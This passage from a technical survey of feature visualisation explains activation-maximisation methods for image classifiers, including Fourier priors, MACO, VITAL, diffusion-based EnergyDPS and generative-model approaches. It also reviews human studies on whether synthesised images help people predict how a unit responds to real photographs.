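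Fourier parameterisation, which Olah and colleagues used for every channel of the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet, takes more explaining. The Fourier transform F describes an image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine. Instead of the pixels, one optimises a list of wave coefficients z, and multiplies each by a factor s that is larger for coarse waves:

x = F⁻¹(s · z)

The factor s applies twice, once when the gradient passes back to z and once when z becomes an image. A wave with s = 0.1 therefore grows 100 times more slowly than one with s = 1 for the same gradient. This changes the path the search takes, and perhaps which local maximum it reaches, but not where the maxima are. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the images improved because the search was faster or because it ended somewhere else. They also combined the parameterisation with jitter, scaling and rotation, so it doesn't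 account for all of the improvement.

These priors mostly correct local properties. An image for "bell pepper" may have plausible colours and edges but still show pieces of pepper scattered everywhere. The priors also work less well outside the setting researchers developed them for. Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, found that simple activation maximisation gave too little insight into medical imaging networks, and that a network's accuracy could rise while its synthesised images became harder to interpret.

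The results for vision transformers are ambiguous. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) applied a Fourier-based method to three convolutional networks and a transformer. All four produced red and black spots for "ladybug", but the transformer's images were more diffuse and had no clear boundaries. They attribute this to attention, which combines information from the whole image, but the diffuse images could equally result from a failure of the prior.

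### MACO: a fixed magnitude spectrum

Some evidence supports the second explanation. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, 2023) made Fourier-based images for all 1,000 logits of a vision transformer and measured the strength of each wave. The images had far more energy in the fine waves than ImageNet photographs do. Images made for older networks such as VGG did not have this excess.

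Their method, MACO, removes the excess by force. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a set of real photographs and optimises only the phases φ:

x = F⁻¹(r · exp(iφ)), with r fixed

Fel and colleagues chose to optimise the phases because people recognise objects mainly by phase. Apart from this, MACO uses only random crops and a little added noise, while the older method uses about a dozen transformations. MACO also averages the pixel gradients over the whole search, which takes no extra computation, and makes the areas with small gradients transparent.

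To test whether the images show their class, Fel and colleagues gave them to six other classifiers. For images synthesised from a ResNet, these classifiers chose the intended class 82% to 97% of the time, compared with 20% to 64% for the Fourier method. For images synthesised from a vision transformer, they did so 48% to 84% of the time, compared with 25% to 62% for the Fourier method.

MACO restricts the search to images with a natural spectrum, but these need not look natural. An image with natural magnitudes and random phases looks like a cloudy texture. The constraint can also hide a fine, unnatural pattern that a network relies on, because the image that would reveal it may need an unnatural spectrum, as Fel and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their experiments, removing the crops, the noise and the transparency raised the logit from 5.12 to 11.7 but made the images less like real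 ones.

### VITAL: matching the features of real images

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) replaced maximisation with matching to real images. They adjust the synthetic image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of a set of real reference images, usually 50. For a class, the references are random training images of that class. For a unit in a middle layer, they are the image patches that activate it most strongly.

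The comparison matches activations to reference values by rank. Suppose a channel has activations 5, 1, 4 and 6 at four positions in the synthetic image, and the sorted reference values are 0, 0, 2 and 6. The largest activation gets the largest reference value as its target, the second largest gets the second largest, and so on, so the targets are 2, 0, 0 and 6. The loss is the mean squared difference, (9 + 1 + 16 + 0)/4 = 6.5. This loss penalises a muzzle detector for firing all over the image if it fires in only a few places in real photographs, but doesn't constrain where the muzzle appears.

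For units in middle layers, VITAL multiplies each activation by a relevance score for the target unit. Without this weighting, grass could appear in the image for a beak detector because birds often stand on grass. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, so they may share its faults. Sixt and colleagues found that one common form of that method produces results that hardly depend on a network's last layers.

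Görgün and colleagues synthesised three images for every ImageNet class and compared VITAL with the Fourier method, MACO and DeepInversion, an older method that also uses feature statistics but optimises the class score directly. The results for a ResNet50 were:

| Method | Classified as intended by the ResNet50 | FID (lower is better) | Classified as intended by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.30% | 422.44 | 6.73% |
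| MACO | 29.43% | 360.74 | 12.87% |
| DeepInversion | 100.00% | 35.76 | 29.90% |
| VITAL | 99.90% | 58.79 | 66.62% |
| Real photographs | – | – | 69.11% |

FID measures how far the features of synthetic images are from those of real ones, so it is hardly an independent test of VITAL, which matches such features by design. CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text, is a better test, and VITAL's images scored close to real photographs on it. For the vision transformer ViT-L-16, CLIP assigned the intended class to 68.17% of VITAL's images and 3.93% of MACO's.

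MACO's low scores are hard to reconcile with Fel and colleagues' results, in which other networks usually recognised the images from a ResNet. The two studies used different versions of the network and different image sizes. The ResNet50's accuracy on MACO's images fell from 29.43% to 2.10% when Görgün and colleagues made them larger, so image size evidently affects the scores. Some of VITAL's lead may therefore depend on how they ran the other methods.

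They also tested 90 units in middle layers, comparing the synthetic images with the 50 real images that excited each unit most. The probability that a synthetic image excited the unit more than one of these real images was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.26 for MACO. Although the Fourier method and MACO are designed to maximise activation, their images usually excited a unit less than the real images did.

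In one study, 42 people predicted which of two partly covered photographs would activate a unit more. For nine units in middle layers, they were right 95.24% of the time with VITAL, 88.89% with MACO and 87.30% with the Fourier method. VITAL still loses local detail in a Persian cat and has trouble with the spatial arrangement of an ambulance. On another transformer, ViT-L-32, some classes, such as "scorpion", are not clearly visible.

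A more basic objection is that the standard version of VITAL doesn't include the class logit in its loss when visualising a class. If a network identified greyhounds by the muzzle alone but its earlier layers also detected legs and tails, VITAL's image would show the whole dog. Adding relevance scores for the class removes some of the detail that the network doesn't use to identify it. The image for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, then shows little besides the cap. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between making images easy to interpret and showing only what the network uses.

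The choice of references also matters. Adding 20 images from other classes to the references reduced CLIP's accuracy from 66.62% to 47.30%, while the ResNet50 still classified 99.93% of the images as intended. The network's own label is therefore a poor check on whether the picture is good. A generative model can supply an even stronger prior, but then some of what the image shows may come from the generator.

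### Units with several facets

Many units respond to more than one kind of image. The logit for "grocery store", for example, has to be high both for shelves of fruit and for a shopfront seen from the car park. A single synthesised image can misrepresent such a unit.

Suppose a unit responds to either of two patterns, with a(x) = max(w₁·x, w₂·x), w₁ = (2, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). With the penalty 0.5‖x‖², there are two local maxima, (2, 0) and (0, 1). The first is higher, and a search from (0.1, 0.1) reaches it without revealing the other. If the unit adds the patterns instead, a(x) = w₁·x + w₂·x, the only maximum is (2, 1), a mixture of the two. Simonyan and colleagues' class images likewise combined several aspects of a class in one picture.

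Restarting the search from other random images rarely helps. Erhan and colleagues tried nine starting points per unit, and most led to roughly the same pattern. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) therefore starts from real images. For each class, it groups about 1,300 training images into ten clusters by their activations in a late layer, then averages the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster. Each average is the starting point for one search.

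This gave separate images of red, yellow and green peppers, and of a cinema's seats and its façade. But the researchers chose the number of clusters, so ten images don't mean the unit has ten facets. Some of the images were also not typical of their class. For two of the "grocery store" images, the network's top label was "custard apple" for one and "fig" for the other, with "grocery store" second.

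Olah and colleagues use a diversity term, which needs no real images. They synthesise several images at once and maximise

Σ_i a(x_i) − λ Σ_{i≠j} sim(x_i, x_j)

where λ sets how strongly the images must differ. The similarity depends on which channels in a layer are active together, regardless of position, so moving the same object to another corner doesn't count as a difference. One unit seemed at first to detect the tops of dogs' heads, with both eyes. The diverse images included some without eyes, which suggested that it responded mostly to fur. Real images broadly confirmed this, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

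The term can also create differences that have nothing to do with the unit. Olah and colleagues mention eyes that appear only because the images have to differ somehow. The term also doesn't help interpret a unit whose facets have no common theme, such as one that responded to cats, foxes and cars. Görgün and colleagues clustered the patches that activated one ResNet50 channel and obtained separate images of a mattress and a racing car.

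### From neurons to learned features

A neuron with unrelated facets may be the wrong unit to visualise. Suppose three neurons have the activations h₁ = cat + car, h₂ = car + ball and h₃ = ball + cat, where each word stands for the strength of that feature in the image. Each neuron responds to two features, but the combination (h₁ − h₂ + h₃)/2 equals cat. This combination is a direction in activation space, and activation maximisation works on it just as it does on a single neuron.

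The difficulty is finding such directions. Olah and colleagues found that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than single neurons do. Fel and colleagues used a matrix factorisation to split a layer's activations into a few recurring patterns, then synthesised an image for each. When Görgün and colleagues did the same for "rabbit", the five most important directions corresponded to the face, the ears, the fur, grass and a surface. The grass direction shows that the background contributes to the prediction, which a picture of a typical rabbit might not reveal.

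A sparse autoencoder learns many more directions at once. It is a small network that takes in a layer's activations h, converts them into a longer list of feature activations u, and reconstructs h from them:

u = ReLU(Eh + b), h ≈ Σ_k u_k d_k

E and b are learned weights and biases, and d_k is the direction of feature k. Training minimises the reconstruction error and keeps most u_k at zero for any one image, often through a penalty on their size. This is meant to give each feature a single meaning. To visualise feature k, one maximises u_k(x) with the same update rule as before, passing the gradient through the encoder and then the original network.

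This training does not guarantee that a feature has only one facet, and the features can depend on how many the researcher asks for. The autoencoder is also trained only on activations from real images. A search over pixels can easily produce activations unlike any of these, so a large u_k may reflect only how the encoder happens to respond to unfamiliar activations. Researchers therefore still need image priors and the real images that excite the feature.

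## Reliability of synthesised images as evidence about a unit

People usually look at a synthesised image to find out how a unit behaves on photographs. This relies on a two-step inference, and either step can fail. The image excites the unit more than anything else the search could find, so people conclude that the unit detects whatever the image shows.

Using a synthesised image to explain a unit's response to ordinary photographs requires two inferences. The first is from extreme activations to ordinary ones. Suppose a unit has an activation of 12 for a synthesised image full of dogs' eyes, 5 for the photograph that activates it most, and between 0 and 1 for nearly all other photographs. The eyes may explain the 12, but the difference between 0.2 and 0.8 could depend on something else, such as how much grass is in the picture. The second inference is from synthetic images to natural ones,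 and the unit may reach 12 because of a pattern that no photograph contains. Someone who studies the photographs that activate the unit most, instead of a synthesised image, needs only the first inference.

### Predicting which photograph excites a unit more

If synthesised images show what a unit does, people who have seen them should be able to predict its response to new photographs. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on channels of GoogLeNet, with images made by Olah and colleagues' method. In the main version of the task, participants saw nine reference images that strongly excited a channel and nine that had the opposite effect. They then chose which of two photographs would excite the channel more. One photograph came from the top of the channel's range of responses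 to ImageNet and the other from the bottom, which made the task as easy as possible.

For comparison, the participants also did the task with photographs as references. Their answers were correct in the following percentages of trials:

| Reference images | Synthesised | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest (first experiment, 10 people) | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest (second experiment, 23 people) | 72% | 91% |
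| One strongest only (second experiment) | 64% | 73% |

People who saw no references did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The synthesised images therefore carry information about the channel, but photographs carry more. With photographs, people were also more confident and, in the first experiment, answered correctly about 3.7 seconds faster. Experts did no better than lay people. Borowski and colleagues also tested channels with especially clear images, most of which Olah and colleagues had singled out. People did only slightly better on these than on randomly chosen channels, and the difference was not statistically significant.

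Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage as references because the images to be judged are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how units respond to natural inputs. That is fair, but people can match one bird on a branch to another without knowing whether the bird or the branch excites the unit, so the task doesn't test Olah and colleagues' claim that optimisation separates the two.

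### Covering part of a photograph

A person who knows what causes a unit's activation should be able to predict what happens when that cause is removed. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) based an experiment on this idea in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took photographs that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies of each, covering a different 90-by-90-pixel square in each copy. One square was placed to lower the activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation.

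The study had 323 online participants, and 50 did each of five versions of the task. The versions used synthesised images as references, photographs, a mixture of the two, photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, or no references. Participants were right 60% of the time without references, 67% with synthesised images, and 66% to 67% with each of the other kinds. The two lead researchers also did the task and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the online participants.

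Simple rules that ignore the channel do almost as well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible gives 63% accuracy, as does always choosing the one in which the square covers the area with less contrast. The synthesised images therefore add little to what people can guess from the photograph alone, and there is no sign that they reveal causes better than photographs do.

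The low scores may partly reflect the task. The blurred references showed directly which patch mattered in other photographs, yet they didn't help more than the other references. A square of fixed size can also miss part of the relevant feature, and in some trials the two copies produced similar activations. People tended to do better when the activations differed more.

### Larger models and less extreme photographs

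Both experiments used GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the first task, choosing between two whole photographs, on nine models. The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on about one million to 400 million images. For each model, the researchers drew 84 units at random and collected answers from 30 people per unit. They collected more than 130,000 responses in total, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

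With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. They did slightly worse on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet, though most differences between models were not statistically significant. Synthesised images helped less than photographs for every model tested with both. Zimmermann and colleagues didn't test synthesised images on vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make them for those models at the time.

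Weak activation can't explain why the synthesised images did worse, because Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the search for each unit until the images activated it at least as strongly as any ImageNet photograph. In Görgün and colleagues' later tests, by contrast, images from the Fourier method usually activated a unit less than the best real images did. The comparison between models is less reliable, because researchers had developed the method mainly on GoogLeNet, and Zimmermann and colleagues adapted only the length of the search and the strength of the diversity term to each unit.

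Synthesised images were clearly more helpful for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one. This fits the finding that the gradients of adversarially trained networks lie more along the data manifold, since activation maximisation builds its images from gradients. Even for this network, photographs were still far more helpful than synthesised images.

Zimmermann and colleagues also tested less extreme activations. For two versions of ResNet-50, they kept the same references but took the photographs to be judged from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. Only about 12,800 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images activate the unit more strongly than such a photograph. Yet accuracy with synthesised references fell almost to chance. Accuracy with photographs as references also dropped sharply, and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

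The task would be unfair if the harder photographs excited the unit for a different reason from the references. Zimmermann and colleagues think this unlikely, because each unit's activations had a smooth distribution with a single peak. But a unit could have such a distribution and still respond to dogs at the top of its range and to furry textures lower down. The extreme images would then be a poor guide to the unit's ordinary behaviour, which the drop in accuracy already suggests.

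Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would take more than 200,000 human responses and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore introduced an automatic measure, which correlates well with the human results. The measure makes it practical to compare far more units. But the human participants judged mostly photographs that produced extreme activations, so agreement with them is not evidence that anyone understands a unit's ordinary range of activation.

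### How synthesised images pass through the network

The inference from synthetic to natural input can also be tested without human participants. If a synthesised image for "cat" shows how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same neurons throughout the network as photographs of cats do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Don't trust your eyes* for class units in the last layer of GoogLeNet, where what each unit should detect is known.

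They put pairs of images through the network and computed the rank correlation between the two images' activations at each layer. Two photographs of the same class, such as two cats, gave the highest similarity one could hope for. Photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane, gave the level to expect from unrelated images. They then paired photographs with synthesised images for the same class and placed the result on a scale between these two levels:

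(r_synthetic − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Suppose that in some layer the activations for two photographs of cats correlate at 0.5, those for photographs of a cat and an aeroplane at 0.3, and those for a photograph of a cat and a synthesised cat at 0.34. The score is then (0.34 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.2.

For ten randomly chosen classes, with ten synthesised images each, the score stayed near zero through the first two thirds of the layers. This means that in those layers, a synthesised cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza was. The score rose in the last third, as expected, since the images were designed to excite a unit at the end of the network.

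A reviewer asked whether the synthesised images scored badly only because they were unfamiliar to the network. Geirhos and colleagues then ran the test on two sets of somewhat unfamiliar photographs, one a newer set showing the ImageNet classes and the other showing objects outside those classes. Photographs of the same kind of object were still much more similar to each other than synthesised images were to photographs, except in the last few layers.

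Geirhos and colleagues conclude that synthesised images do not explain how networks process natural ones. The result supports this for one network and one method of synthesis, but it may partly depend on where features appear in the images. The largest layer has 802,816 values, one for each channel at each position, and the correlation compares them one by one. An image with small cats' heads scattered across it would score low even if it excited the right channels, because it would excite them at the wrong positions. Averaging each channel over all positions before the comparison would show how much position affects the result.

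Even a high score would not show that a synthesised image is reliable evidence about a unit. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A synthesised image of cows on grass would score highly but give the wrong idea of what the unit detects.

### What a maximum reveals about a function

Geirhos and colleagues built networks whose synthesised images are unrelated to how the networks behave on natural images. They also asked what one would have to know about a function to rule this out. They considered functions whose input values and output all lie between 0 and 1, and asked whether knowing which inputs give the highest and lowest outputs, and what those outputs are, is enough to predict the output for any other input.

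Someone who knows only a network's lowest and highest outputs, and the inputs that produce them, can always guess the midpoint of the two outputs, which is wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no rule guarantees a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any network and any prediction rule, there is a network with the same two extreme inputs and outputs for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range at some input.

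To see why, take functions of a single number that are lowest at 0 and highest at 1. One function could stay close to 0 until the halfway point and then climb steeply, while another could climb steeply at first and be close to 1 by the halfway point. A large enough ReLU network can represent either, and the extremes don't show which one it has learned. This is the table of results:

| What one knows about the function | Can one predict its value, even approximately? | Can one tell whether it is nearer its maximum or minimum? |
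|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (it curves upwards everywhere) | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
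| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

It is surprising that linear functions with several inputs fail. Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.99x₁ + 0.01(1 − x₂)
g(x₁, x₂) = 0.01x₁ + 0.99(1 − x₂)

Both f and g have their maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 1), but at (1, 1), f is 0.99 and g is 0.01. The limits on the inputs make the two functions look alike by pushing both searches into the same corner. With a norm penalty of 0.5‖x‖² and no limits, the search would return each function's weights, (0.99, −0.01) for f and (0.01, −0.99) for g, which are clearly different. Geirhos and colleagues note that such penalties can help in the linear case, but a deep network is not linear.

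The theory doesn't contradict the experiments in which people did better than chance. A "no" in the table means that prediction fails for some function in the class at some input, possibly one that no camera would produce. Training on photographs may favour functions that people can predict. Geirhos and colleagues leave this question open, and point out that there is currently no way to know in advance whether a particular unit is predictable.

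To look for a sign of predictability, Geirhos and colleagues tested whether people do better on units that behave more linearly, as they should if simple functions are easier to understand from their maxima. For 84 GoogLeNet units, they started the search from strongly activating photographs and measured how far the gradient turned from one step to the next. Units whose gradients turned less at the start tended to score higher in the human experiments, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between angle and score. But a second measure, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, had almost no correlation with the scores (0.02). The researchers regard the evidence as preliminary.

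### Newer methods

Since 2025, researchers have tried to make synthesised images more natural, or to show more than what activates a unit most strongly. VITAL, a method by Görgün and colleagues, synthesises images whose activations match those of real images. In a study, 58 participants rated how well images from VITAL and older methods fitted a class name, or the real patches that excited a unit. They also described the images in their own words, and a language model measured how close each description was to the class name. VITAL did better than the older methods on all three tasks, and its median similarity for the descriptions was more than 0.2 higher.

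These tasks measure whether people recognise what an image shows, but a recognisable image may not tell them how the unit behaves. The comparison with real patches also favours a method that imitates such patches. The smaller study is more relevant because people had to predict a unit's response to partly covered photographs. But its task was probably much easier than the one in the 2021 experiment, since people scored 87% even with the older Fourier method, against 67% with a similar method in 2021.

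Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose explaining a unit by a whole distribution of images instead of a maximum. Let p(x) be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the unit's activation. Among all distributions whose average activation reaches a chosen level, the one closest to p is

q(x) = p(x) · exp(β s(x)) / Z

where β is larger the higher the chosen level is, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

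Suppose that 90% of photographs give an activation of 0, 9% give 1 and 1% give 3. With β = 1, the shares become about 67%, 18% and 15%, and with β = 2 they become about 16%, 12% and 72%. A sample from q therefore includes ordinary activations as well as extreme ones. Showing only photographs above a threshold is less stable, because raising the threshold from just below 1 to just above 1 increases the share of selected photographs with an activation of 3 from 10% to 100%.

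Zhou and colleagues prove that the distribution q is at least as close to the distribution of natural images as one made by selecting images above an activation threshold, when both have the same average activation. The proof doesn't show that people predict a unit's responses better from samples of q than from images selected by threshold. The method draws its samples with a diffusion model, which can introduce its own biases.

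### From hypothesis to check

Geirhos and colleagues still consider synthesised images useful for suggesting hypotheses about a unit, though not for confirming them, and recommend looking at photographs from the dataset as well. The 2021 experiment offers little direct support for this advice, because people who saw both kinds of image did no better than people who saw only one. Photographs don't guarantee a correct reading either, since two functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still behave differently close to them. But photographs can support a particular reading, as when real images confirmed that an apparent dog-head detector responded mostly to fur.

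A more direct check is to alter photographs. If a synthesised image suggests that a unit detects floppy ears, one can collect photographs of dogs that excite the unit to different degrees, cover the ears in each, and compare the drop in activation with the drop from covering an equally large area elsewhere. If covering the ears causes a larger drop only in the photographs that excite the unit most, the hypothesis describes the unit only at high activations. The covering may itself disturb the network, as in deletion tests, so the check is worth repeating with different fillings, or with upright ears in place of the floppy ones.

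## Activation maximisation in the latent space of a generative model

Hand-made priors correct an image's colours and edges, but they can't make the search draw one whole pepper instead of scattered pieces. A generative model can, because it has learned what whole objects look like. Instead of searching for pixels x that maximise the activation a(x), one searches for a latent code z whose image G(z) does so:

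z* = arg max [a(G(z)) − R(z)]

R is a penalty that keeps the code in its usual range. The generator and the predictor both stay fixed. By the chain rule, the gradient for the code is

∂a/∂z = Jᵀ · ∂a/∂x

where the matrix J has one column for each entry of the code, showing how the image changes when that entry changes. The search therefore uses the pixel gradient only in directions in which the generator can change the image.

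For the two credit models, suppose the code consists of gender and income, and the generator computes taxes from income, so that G(g, m) = (g, m, 0.4m). The gradient with respect to the code is (0.9, 0.1) for model A and (0.9, 400.1 − 0.4 · 1000) = (0.9, 0.1) for model B. With the penalty 0.5‖z‖², both searches end at an applicant with an income of 0.1 and taxes of 0.04, so model B's impossible applicant no longer appears. However, the search can no longer show how a model responds to inputs the generator cannot produce.

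### A generator trained on a classifier's features

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced this search for ImageNet classifiers, under the name DGN-AM, in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016). They trained a generator to reconstruct photographs from the features of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. The generator was trained to produce images that resembled the original photographs, had similar features, and could not be distinguished from real photographs by a discriminator.

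Nguyen and colleagues tried generators for four of CaffeNet's layers. The best images came from fc6, the first fully connected layer, whose code has 4,096 entries. Codes from convolutional layers gave images full of repeated fragments, even though generators for earlier layers reconstruct real photographs more accurately. Each entry of a convolutional code describes only a small region, so the search has to adjust every region separately, and no entry determines whether the whole picture shows one robin or four. The entries of fc6 draw on the whole image. The researchers add that convolutional codes are much longer, which may make them harder to search.

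The objective for fc6 is

a(G(z)) − 0.005‖z‖

They also computed the range of each code entry on real photographs and clipped the entry to between 0 and three standard deviations. The lower limit is 0 because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Clipping improved the images substantially, since a generator can produce nonsense when given a code unlike any in its training. They chose the penalty, step size and search length that gave the best-looking images, so the settings were tuned for plausibility. They found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it activated the unit.

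The generator was trained only on ImageNet photographs, but it also produced convincing scenes for an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of places. It worked less well for a modified network that classified human actions in video frames. For other architectures trained on ImageNet, image quality fell slightly for GoogLeNet and more for a 50-layer ResNet. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the generator may suit other networks less well because it is built around CaffeNet's features, or that gradients may pass poorly through deep networks. Under either explanation, the worse images are not evidence that the ResNet has learned a less precise representation of the class. The generator also produced poor images of human and animal faces, even for CaffeNet, so it is poorly suited to studying units that respond to faces.

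The argument that synthesis separates an object from its surroundings is weaker with a learned prior than with a hand-made one. If the image for "lawn mower" contains grass, the unit may have learned to respond to grass, but the generator may also have added it because most mowers in its training images were on lawns. Ruling out the second explanation takes separate tests.

### From one best image to many

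DGN-AM produces images with little variety. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it kept producing a close-up of a flower against a green background, much like the nine photographs that activated the unit most. Other photographs of cardoons are far more varied. Activating two units together adds a little variety. Nguyen and colleagues describe in their 2019 survey how combining "bird" with "apron" and "bird" with "candles" gives two distinct birds.

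Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, replaced the search for a maximum with a procedure for drawing samples. In pixel space, each step is

x ← x + ε₁ ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(c|x)/∂x + noise

where p(x) is the density of natural images, p(c|x) is the classifier's probability for class c, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation ε₃. The first term moves the image towards a more typical picture of anything at all. The second moves it towards a picture that the classifier assigns to class c with more confidence. The noise makes the search wander, so that it visits many images instead of settling on one.

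Suppose inputs are single numbers, natural inputs follow a standard Gaussian, and the slope of log p(c|x) is 2 throughout the relevant range. The realism term is then −x. If ε₁ and ε₂ are equal and there is no noise, every search ends at x = 2, where the two terms cancel. With the right amount of noise, the search keeps moving and its positions follow a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Without the realism term, x keeps rising as long as the slope stays positive.

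Older methods are special cases of this rule. Setting (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃) to (0, 1, 0) gives plain gradient ascent on the class score, which produces the unrecognisable fooling images. Setting them to (λ, 1, 0) adds a norm penalty, which amounts to assuming that natural images follow a Gaussian distribution.

Nobody can write down p(x), but the rule needs only the gradient of its logarithm. A denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove Gaussian noise of variance σ² from its input, supplies an estimate:

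∂log p(x)/∂x ≈ (D(x) − x)/σ²

D(x) is the cleaned-up version of x, so the difference D(x) − x points from x towards more typical inputs. For the standard Gaussian and σ = 0.1, the best possible denoiser returns x/1.01. At x = 2 the estimate is (1.9802 − 2)/0.01 = −1.98, close to the true value of −2.

This procedure modelled images poorly and explored them slowly when applied to pixels, so Nguyen and colleagues applied it to fc6 codes instead. Using a separate denoiser for the codes produced images much like DGN-AM's. The images became better and more varied when the generator and CaffeNet together served as the denoiser, with the generator turning each code into an image and CaffeNet turning the image back into a code.

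Their best version used ε₁ = 10⁻⁵, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 10⁻¹⁷. The last of these scales the noise, and noise that small is lost to rounding when a computer adds it to a number near 1, so in practice the procedure is hardly random. The derivation guarantees samples from p(x|c) only for suitable values of the three multipliers. It is therefore better to treat the images as a varied collection than as a fair sample of what the classifier accepts.

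The variety is still useful, because it can reveal things a unit responds to that a single best image would leave out. For unit 196 of a CaffeNet-like network, which earlier researchers had called a face detector, the method produced human faces, dogs' faces and things that barely resemble faces, such as the windows of a house.

### The closest distribution with a given activation

This rule needs a class probability, which hidden units and learned features don't have. Zhou and colleagues' exponentially tilted distribution, q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x))/Z, needs only an activation s(x). A short proof shows that no other distribution with the same average activation m is closer to the distribution of natural images.

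Choose β so that the average of s under q is m, and let r be any other distribution with the same average. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of r from p is the average, under r, of log(r/p). Splitting the fraction into r/q and q/p gives

KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖q) + average of log(q/p) under r

Since log(q/p) = βs(x) − log Z, its average under r is βm − log Z for every r with average activation m. The only part of KL(r‖p) that varies is therefore KL(r‖q), which is never negative and is zero only if r equals q. So q has the smallest divergence from p.

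In the standard Gaussian example, with s(x) = x, keeping only the inputs above 2 retains 2.3% of them. Their average activation is 2.37, and the divergence is −log 0.02275 = 3.78. Tilting the Gaussian by exp(βx) instead moves its centre to β without changing its width. An average of 2.37 therefore requires β = 2.37, which gives a divergence of β²/2 = 2.82.

The two distributions also contain different inputs:

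| Activation | Share when keeping only inputs above 2 | Share in the tilted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 0% | 35% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 73% | 20% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 21% | 18% |
| Above 3 | 6% | 27% |

Most inputs selected by a threshold only just exceed it, which Zhou and colleagues call boundary bias.

Ordinary activation maximisation with a penalty searches for the peak of such a distribution. In high dimensions, the peak can be quite unlike a sample. For example, a standard Gaussian over 150,528 pixel values is densest at the uniform grey image in which every value is 0, but practically every sample looks like static and lies at a distance of about 388 (the square root of 150,528) from that image.

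### Steering a diffusion model

To draw from the tilted distribution, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model as p. In their method, EnergyDPS, each denoising step has an extra part:

1. From the current noisy image, the diffusion model estimates what the finished image will look like.
2. The predictor computes the activation s for this estimate.
3. The method takes the usual denoising step, then shifts the image along the gradient of s, in proportion to β.

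Computing s on the estimate matters because the predictor has not been trained on very noisy images. Neither network needs further training. The proof that the samples follow the tilted distribution assumes that the approximation meets certain conditions, and the estimate is necessarily vague early in the process.

EnergyDPS was tested on a convolutional network from DINOv3, a family of vision models trained without labels. The units were features learned by a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The experiment used 100 randomly chosen features with high activations and compared EnergyDPS with MACO, which fixes an image's magnitude spectrum, and DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt. Four people and two language models, GPT-5.4 and a version of Gemini 3, saw four images per feature from each method without knowing which method made them. These raters described what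 the images had in common and rated its clarity from 1 to 4.

| | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 16.51 | 15.34 | 16.20 |
| Image quality (QualiCLIP) | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Image quality (NRQM) | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Clarity, human raters | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| Clarity, GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Clarity, Gemini | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

The raters' descriptions also agreed most for EnergyDPS. Its images are clearly easier to interpret at similar activations, though the study had only four human raters. But the raters didn't have to predict how a feature would respond to a new photograph, the task on which real photographs had beaten synthesised images. They also didn't rate real photographs, so the study doesn't show that EnergyDPS is better than looking through a dataset. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their prior, like MACO's,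 may hide unnatural patterns. EnergyDPS also takes more time and memory than methods that optimise a single image.

### Searching for a text prompt

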